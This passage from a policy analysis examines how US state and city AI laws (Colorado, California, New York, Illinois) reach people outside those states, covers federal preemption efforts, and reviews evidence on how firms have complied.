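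Even when the documents reach other states, a borrower in Georgia benefits only indirectly. Her lender learns from them that the model performs poorly for people with short credit histories, and may or may not act on it. An impact assessment that the firm keeps to itself also helps people outside the state indirectly, if the firm finds a fault and corrects the national model.

Public documents reach people more directly, because anyone can read them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law needs no residence test because the duty depends on training a very large model. It does not single out a group of people to protect, so it makes little sense to ask whether a firm extends the rule to people outside California. The choice left to the firm is mostly whether to apply the documented practices elsewhere.

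### Changing how a model behaves

The case that a duty can't be split by state is strongest for rules on a model's behaviour. xAI argued that Colorado's rules would force it to change Grok for the whole country. Whether a developer faces that problem depends on how late in development it can make a separate version of the model for one state.

The cheapest way to vary a chatbot's behavior by state is to change its *system prompt*, the instructions it receives before the user's message. If a firm believes a user is in Illinois, it can add a paragraph telling the model not to act as a therapist. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, a 200-token instruction costs $0.0004 per answer, or $400 for a million answers. Testing costs more, because a model can ignore an instruction or a user can persuade it to, and the firm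 has to test each state's version separately.

A filter gives the firm somewhat more reliable control. It is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if it breaks a rule. The firm can turn the filter on for one state without changing the model, but it will block some harmless conversations and miss some forbidden ones. Both methods suit rules about what a chatbot may say.

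Instructions and output filters are less suited to rules about bias in decisions. If a model underrates applicants from some groups, telling it to be fair may not fix the problem, and a filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect a pattern across thousands. The firm may have to train a second version. Developers can often do this by giving a finished model extra training, which costs far less than starting again. Only a rule about the initial training would require developers to build two models from scratch.

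The size of the model also affects how an employer can comply in a single state. Illinois's employment law forbids employers to use postal codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. If an employer's scoring model uses a few dozen facts about each applicant, its engineers can remove the postal code and retrain the model quickly. If the new version predicted equally well, they would probably use it everywhere. If it predicted much worse, they could keep the old one for jobs outside Illinois. An employer that uses a general chatbot to read applicants' CVs could instead delete the addresses from the CVs beforehand, and only for jobs in Illinois.

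Developers, unlike deployers, may also not know where the people affected by their models live. When a hospital sends a request to a model over the internet, the hospital knows the patient's state, but the developer may receive only the text. The hospital would have to attach the patient's state to each request, or the developer would have to assign the duty to the hospital by contract. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can write conditions into the licence, but it cannot adjust the model's behaviour to each user's state.

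xAI's argument is therefore persuasive for models that people download and for rules about initial training, and weak for instructions and filters on a service that a company runs itself. Few of the rules in the table require a change in behaviour at all. The 2024 Act's duty to take reasonable care against discrimination was the main example, and Colorado dropped it. Illinois still forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment, but an employer can comply by switching the tool off for its Illinois jobs.

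### Bans

A ban costs the firm everything it would have earned from each user, so *c* equals *m* in the cost model. A firm that follows the ban everywhere gives up all its earnings from the product, while a firm that follows it only in the state that imposed it gives up that state's share and pays to keep its residents out. A firm would withdraw nationally only if it would earn less from the remaining users than it would spend on sorting them, or if it had reasons beyond cost.

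A company that offers an AI therapist can block access from Illinois and keep operating in Indiana, because the ban in the Illinois therapy law applies to services offered to the public in Illinois.

Texas's bans require much less of ordinary firms. They prohibit developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. A firm with no such intent doesn't have to change anything in Texas or elsewhere. Other provisions bind only government. For example, public bodies may not use AI to identify people from biometric data or images gathered online without their consent, if this would infringe their legal rights.

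### What legislatures copied

Senator Robert Rodriguez, the sponsor of Colorado's 2024 Act, based it partly on a bill by Senator James Maroney of Connecticut. Maroney's bill failed in 2024 after Connecticut's governor opposed it, but the state passed an AI act two years later. Virginia's legislature approved a bill similar to Colorado's in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

Texas's AI law resembled Colorado's more closely in draft than in its final form. An early draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* by Capriglione, the state representative who sponsored the law, begins its definitions with "algorithmic discrimination", a central term in Colorado's Act. The draft would have regulated how "certain business entities" use AI and report on it, including through impact assessments. The final law dropped those assessments. It forbids intentional discrimination and states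 that unequal results alone do not prove intent. In *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws*, the law firm Moore & Van Allen still finds elements of both Colorado's Act and the EU's AI Act in the final law. It mostly keeps their idea of a single statute on AI, with few of their specific mechanisms.

Rules for the largest models have spread with fewer losses. New York Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to California's SB 53. In June 2026, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker was about to sign a similar law in Illinois, the only one of the three to require audits by outside firms. The article also reported that Virginia took up the idea of independent verification but only told officials to study whether it would work.

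For some duties under these frontier-model laws, meeting the strictest state's requirement also meets the others. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident and New York gives it 72 hours, so a report ready within 72 hours meets both deadlines, though the developer still has to send it to two state offices. An outside audit for Illinois would cover the same model that Californians and New Yorkers use.

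Copying California's safety framework rule adds less than copying did for breach notices. New Yorkers could already read the framework that California required, but in 2004 they had no right to be told about a breach. A second state's copy mainly lets its own officials enforce the rule and keeps the duty in force if California repeals its law.

Laws on automated decisions have moved in the opposite direction. Colorado was the only state to enact a law requiring private firms to conduct impact assessments, give notices and prevent discrimination, and it dropped that combination before any firm had to comply.

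### Why Colorado rewrote its law

Governor Jared Polis had misgivings about the 2024 Act when he signed it, and the legislature later postponed it from February to June 2026. The National Law Review (2026) describes two years of delays and failed amendments, followed by the federal lawsuit. Businesses objected most to the duties to manage risk and assess impact, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

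A threat by firms to leave a state can change a law even if none of them leaves, and such a threat seems to have played a part in Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business there. Firms have an interest in saying this, and the warning was never tested because the Act never took effect. But legislators had seen some employers close remote jobs to Coloradans in 2021, which made the warning easier to believe.

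The lawsuit probably sped up the rewrite but cannot have started it, since attempts to amend the Act began well before xAI sued in April 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* also cites pressure from the Trump administration's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws.

Colorado's rewrite of its law changed who is likely to benefit outside the state. The new definition of a consumer directly covers some outsiders. But the legislature removed the yearly impact assessment and the duty of care, which a firm with one national model would have found hard to limit to Coloradans, and kept human review, which is easy to limit. A Georgian with no connection to Colorado can therefore expect less from the new law than from the old one. She can still expect a public notice and any fixes her lender makes because of the developer's documents.

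### The federal response

Congress considered blocking state AI laws before most of those in the table took effect. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to look for ways to override state rules, and criticised Colorado's 2024 Act by name.

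An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can displace one. The order's clearest result so far is the Justice Department's decision to join xAI against Colorado.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper explains that it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model, and that development covers what a developer does before deployment. The draft would probably displace much of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with AB 2013's rule on training data. It would probably spare Local Law 144, the Illinois employment law and most of SB 26-189, since these govern how firms use AI on people. It would therefore displace state rules that already reach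 the whole country and leave most of the rules that depend on residence in place.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the draft as a single standard that state attorneys general and the federal government would both enforce. But on June 16 a group of 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the two parties, asked Congress to remove the provision overriding state laws, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that it would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly.

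Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set national standards for transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In a statement from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters of California contrasted the bill's uniform standards with separate rules in fifty states.

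Duties that concern the model itself are good candidates for one national rule. A developer tests a model once, the risks cross state lines, and following three states' frameworks for the same product mostly adds paperwork. California is also in effect setting national policy, though people elsewhere cannot vote for its legislators. These reasons support replacing the state laws with a federal law of similar strength, but they give little support to a federal law that removes state duties without replacing them.

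Duties that apply to decisions about individuals are easier to split by state. Lenders and employers already deal with different state rules, and they usually know where an applicant lives or where a job is. Differing rules do burden firms, especially small ones, but a firm can meet most of these duties in one state without changing its service in another.

Colorado's experience only partly supports the argument that states should experiment because they act and correct themselves quickly. The state replaced a law that many found unworkable, but it did so before the law took effect, so nobody learned whether impact assessments would have reduced discrimination or how much they would have cost. New York City's audit rule provides better evidence because it has been in force for over three years.

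By September, senators were working on a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

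Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate Democratic leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers. Axios had expected a Democratic House to favour the party's own framework over Trahan's bipartisan deal. No federal law had displaced the state rules by late November, so firms preparing for January 1, 2027, still had to plan for new duties under Colorado, California and New York law.

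## How firms have responded to state and city AI rules

Nobody can yet observe how firms comply with Colorado's AI law, the main American example of a residence-based AI rule, because it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The evidence so far comes from rules with other triggers, such as where a job is or where a company offers a service. Researchers have searched systematically for signs of compliance with New York City's hiring law, but the evidence on the other rules is mainly press reports, company statements and documents on public websites.

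| Rule | What firms did | Response | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | The chatbot Ash turned away new users in the state | Exclusion | Good for this company, but there is no count of others |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Few employers posted a bias audit | Non-compliance, or outside the law | Good counts with an unclear meaning |
| California AB 2013 | Large developers posted training-data summaries that anyone can read | Uniform adoption | Good, since the summaries cite the statute |
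| California SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks | Uniform adoption | Weak on cause, since several frameworks are older than the law |
| State chatbot laws | Companies added protections for users everywhere | Uniform adoption | Weak on cause, since lawsuits and investigations came at the same time |
| New York pricing notice | Uber and others show the notice in New York | Differentiation | Fair, but nobody has published a comparison between states |

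### A therapy chatbot leaves Illinois

Illinois's therapy law, which the governor signed on August 1, 2025, makes it illegal to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy" to the public in the state without a licensed professional, as quoted by the think tank AEI. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

Within about a week, people in Illinois could no longer create a profile on Ash, a chatbot that its maker advertises as the "first AI designed for therapy". In a pop-up quoted in Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist*, the company told them that Illinois was still working out its policies on services like Ash, and added, "In the meantime, we've decided not to operate in Illinois."

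By October the company was using its message to campaign against the law. People who downloaded Ash in Illinois saw a request to email their legislators, according to *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025). The company argued that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash but left general chatbots free to cause harm.

The law almost certainly caused the withdrawal, given the timing and wording of both messages. Ash could hardly have claimed that the law did not cover it, given how it advertised itself. It is less clear how complete the withdrawal was, because neither report covers people in Illinois who already had profiles or explains how Ash identifies new users there. If it relies on IP addresses, someone who lives in Chicago could sign up during a trip to Indiana. That gap matters less than it would under a residence-based law, because Illinois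 regulates services offered to the public in the state.

A competitor, Earkick, stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Shastri that much about the Illinois law was still "very muddy". In late September 2025, the company changed its website's description of its cartoon panda from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Illinois exempts apps sold only as self-help, according to Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*. The new wording could help Earkick argue, at almost no cost, that the ban doesn't apply.

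The new description appeared to readers in every state, which was a form of uniform adoption, although the chatbot itself may not have changed. It is also unclear why Earkick changed the description. Nevada had passed a similar ban in June, and Earkick had changed its wording before for commercial reasons. It had started calling the panda a therapist after users did so in reviews, because the word helped people find the app in searches.

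Other companies said they were changing nothing until the law became clearer. Many of the state laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use for therapy even though their makers do not market them for it. Some Pornhub users moved to sites without age checks, and people in Illinois who could not join Ash might similarly have turned to general chatbots, but no one has measured whether they did.

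A company that withdraws from Illinois and the other states with AI therapy bans can still be sued under older laws elsewhere. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, under the state's medical licensing law. A state investigator had found a character that posed as a psychiatrist and gave an invalid licence number.

### The missing audits in New York City

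Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers must publish yearly audits that test their hiring tools for bias by race and sex. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

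*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. They looked for an audit and the notice that employers must give candidates about the tool.

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
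|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in the city | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students did not apply for the jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

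These figures do not measure non-compliance, because most of the employers may have had no duty to publish anything. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, a bank that uses software to score applicants and interviews the 20 with the highest scores needs an audit, but a bank that gives the same software's score equal weight with a recruiter's rating does not. Each bank decides for itself which description fits and does not have to explain its decision to anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

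The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs based in New York City. This company excluded a feature by its own account, though it is unnamed and is only one case. The city's applicants may have benefited if a person assessed them instead.

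Some employers probably broke the law. In interviews for a related study, auditors said that clients with tools covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of another employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Employers have a reason to hide poor results, since rejected applicants could use them in a discrimination suit. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, which is consistent with selective publication but doesn't prove it.

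A longer search found more audits but did not change the general picture. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, but these included only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The paper cites an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Such software does not always rank or reject people, so the gap greatly overstates any non-compliance. The search must also have missed a few audits, because the city keeps no public register and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

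The city could have questioned employers directly, but it did little checking. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

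A lax review process lowers the expected penalty for ignoring the law or reading it narrowly. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. As a hypothetical example, if an audit costs $20,000 and an employer sees a 1 in 200 chance of a $100,000 fine, the expected fine is $500. Skipping the audit would save the employer an expected $19,500 and avoid the risk that a bad result helps someone sue.

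Employers may publish more audits today than they did in 2023 and 2024, when both searches for audits took place. Since then, the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

### Training-data summaries under AB 2013

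Large AI developers responded very differently to California's AB 2013, which requires a public summary of the data used to train a generative AI system. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each posted one by January 1, 2026, the day the law took effect. Smaller companies also posted summaries. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is dated ten days before the deadline.

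The law's effect on these documents is easy to establish because the companies cite it. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* begins by noting that the company offers its systems in California. QuillBot, a writing-software company, describes its page *AI Models and Training Data* as meeting the California law "and similar, applicable laws". This suggests that the company expects other legislatures to copy the rule and wants one page to satisfy them all.

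Anyone in the country can read these pages, so a company's main choice is how much to disclose. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's.

OpenAI also publishes a separate summary for Europe, in a different format from its California one. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers one named model and lists OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the provider, while the California summary describes the company's systems together. Both documents are public, so a Californian who finds the European one can read it too.

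The leading developers probably complied with AB 2013 so quickly because a missing summary would be obvious. OpenAI is widely known to build generative AI, whereas an outsider cannot tell which employers use a hiring tool covered by Local Law 144. The summary also takes little effort to produce if a few general paragraphs are enough. The threat of a fine does not explain their speed. Davis+Gilbert notes that AB 2013 contains no specific penalty, whereas Local Law 144 does.

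Compliance may be much lower among less conspicuous firms. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says the statute may cover companies that materially change another developer's model, and that many developers had been waiting to see what the largest ones would publish. There is no count of how many then followed, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* provides one for the EU's equivalent rule. The lab's researchers found gaps even within one company. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. The researchers could not tell whether this broke the rule, because Sol might not need its own summary if it was built on Luna.

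xAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with its legal position. It is challenging AB 2013 partly on the ground that compliance would reveal trade secrets, yet the AI Accountability Lab assessed a summary that xAI had published for its chatbot Grok under the EU rule. The two laws may require different details, so this does not defeat xAI's claim. LawAI makes a similar point about its competitors. If California accepts their general summaries, xAI will probably have to show that its own summary would be materially more revealing.

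A posted summary may also be wrong or incomplete. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that outsiders can rarely check a summary by questioning the finished model. A model may have learned from a book without reproducing its text, and outsiders cannot tell from its answers whether the people in its training data gave consent. They argue that some checks would need access to the data, for example through a service that confirms whether a particular document is in the training set. California requires only the summary. The evidence for uniform adoption therefore shows that the documents exist, but it is poor evidence that they are accurate.

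### Safety frameworks and protections for young users

The safety frameworks that large developers publish are harder to attribute to California's SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks for severe risks by mid-2024, more than a year before California enacted the law. Each framework applied to models used around the world.

Before SB 53, a developer that withdrew its framework or departed from it faced only criticism. California can now fine a large developer that fails to publish a framework or does not follow it. Researchers could test whether the law also changed the frameworks' content by comparing versions from before and after January 2026, as Frankenreiter did with privacy policies and the GDPR. New frameworks from companies that previously had none would be better evidence of the law's effect than new editions of existing ones.

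Chatbot companies also introduced protections nationwide, often for young users, while states were passing laws on the subject. New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, covers chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. These chatbots must direct users who show signs of self-harm to crisis help, and must remind all users at the start of each session and every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

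OpenAI announced in August, three months before New York's law took effect, that ChatGPT would suggest a break during long sessions. The suggestion resembles the reminder the law requires, but it does not tell users that ChatGPT is a machine. Newspapers had just reported that some people experienced delusions during long conversations with chatbots, and that publicity explains the change at least as well as the law does.

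In October 2025 Character.AI went further and announced that it would bar all users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. New York's law did not require this ban, which applied everywhere, so avoiding the cost of a separate New York version does not fully explain the decision. Families had already sued Character.AI, the Texas attorney general had opened an investigation in August, and the FTC had ordered it and six other companies in September to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children.

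State legislation may still have contributed. Lopopolo counts more than 70 chatbot bills in 36 states in the first three months of 2026, and a company that expects many such laws has reason to build its protections early. But the lawsuits, federal inquiries and bad publicity concerned a company's national product, so they would have pushed the company towards one national policy even if no state had passed a chatbot law.

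### A pricing notice for New Yorkers

New York's law on personalised prices is a better example of differentiation. Since November 2025, a business that uses someone's personal data to set a price for them has had to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Proskauer explains that the duty covers prices for New York consumers.

The notice soon appeared on delivery and taxi apps. *How to Test New York's Algorithmic Pricing Law* (Nguyen, 2025) mentions reports of it on DoorDash, Uber and Uber Eats. According to the technology site TechSpot, Uber acknowledged that it shows the notice to shoppers in New York as the law requires, while Lyft did not comment. Uber's statement implies that people elsewhere do not see the notice, but none of these accounts describes anyone checking the same app in New Jersey.

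Adding a sentence to a screen costs almost nothing, but the cost theory still predicts that companies that expect the notice to reduce sales will show it only where they must. A warning next to a price might discourage many customers, which an opt-out link does not. Retailers sued to stop the law and called the notice "ominous", and a former Walmart pricing executive warned that it could make shoppers suspicious of discounts that save them money.

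Uber displays the notice even though a spokesperson said the company considers only geographic factors and demand at the time when setting prices. Uber may treat a customer's location as personal data, or it may display the notice as a precaution. Justin Kloczko, a researcher at Consumer Watchdog, said that when he and his wife requested the same ride to a Chicago airport at the same time, both Uber and Lyft quoted him a much higher price. A single comparison cannot establish why the prices differed, but if personal data was the reason, New York's law would not have required a notice because the ride was in Illinois.

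A missing notice is as ambiguous as a missing bias audit, because the company may never have personalised its prices, may have stopped doing so for New Yorkers, or may be breaking the law. In January 2026 the state attorney general's office wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart to ask about what the office called "substantial price variations among shoppers", the payments news site PYMNTS reports.

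Companies may soon face a more expensive choice in New York. The state legislature has passed a bill that would largely ban personalised pricing, and as of November 19 the governor was still deciding whether to sign it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The New York City Council has passed its own ban. A national retailer could comply by charging New Yorkers a standard price and continuing to personalise prices elsewhere. It would probably do so if personalised prices earn it much money, since it already has to know which customers are in New York to show them the notice.

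For other AI products, most documented differences between states involve products or features that companies withdrew or withheld, such as Ash in Illinois and face-recognition features in Illinois and Texas. There could be many less visible differences. Utah, for example, requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before the first conversation, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. A company could easily show those disclosures only in Utah, and people in other states would have no way of knowing.

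### How to measure the responses

No one appears to have published a test comparing the same AI services from several states, or to have surveyed compliance staff about whether their firms extend a state's AI rule to customers elsewhere. The closest substitute is the 26 replies that Wright and colleagues received, which mostly concerned whether the law applied at all.

Colorado's new law provides a good opportunity to do better. A study could recruit real loan applicants, with their consent, and have them apply to the same out-of-state lenders. Scans through a VPN would not be enough because they change only where a person appears to be. The study would need four kinds of applicant to separate residence from presence:

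| Applicant's home | Where the applicant applies | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Colorado | Whether the lender complies in the simplest case |
| Colorado | Georgia | Whether it still recognises a resident who is travelling |
| Georgia | Colorado | Whether it treats visitors as residents |
| Georgia | Georgia | Whether it extends the rule to people with no link to Colorado |

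Counting links or notices can be misleading, as Walmart's opt-out link showed. The researchers should instead record what each rejected applicant receives, including whether a person reconsiders the decision when the applicant asks.

A rise in protection for Georgians would not by itself prove that Colorado's law had spread, because lenders might have been improving their service anyway. The study therefore needs a comparison group of similar lenders that do no business in Colorado. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of lenders offering human review changes as follows:

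| Lenders | Applicants | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do business in Colorado | Coloradans | 10% | 70% |
| Do business in Colorado | Georgians | 10% | 30% |
| Do no business in Colorado | Georgians | 10% | 15% |

The last row suggests that five percentage points of the increase would have happened without the law. That leaves an effect of 55 points for Coloradans and 15 for Georgians. Of the lenders that began to offer review to Coloradans because of the law, about 27% (15/55) also offered it to Georgians. With 200 lenders in each group, the margin of error on the 15 points would be at most about ten points either way, which is small enough to distinguish the effect from zero but too large to measure it precisely.

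A lender that offers no protections to anyone is harder to assess, because it may not use AI in its decisions. Researchers could confidentially survey the same lenders about what tools they use, whether they think the law covers them, and which customers receive each protection. Comparing the answers with applicants' experiences would show how far companies' accounts can be trusted. Some lenders would refuse to answer, and only an official with the power to demand records could settle those cases.

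The study could use a similar method for chatbots and shopping apps, with testers in Illinois, New York and Utah and in states without such rules. Researchers can no longer record what companies did before those laws. In Colorado, researchers would have to collect the first round of results before January 1, 2027.
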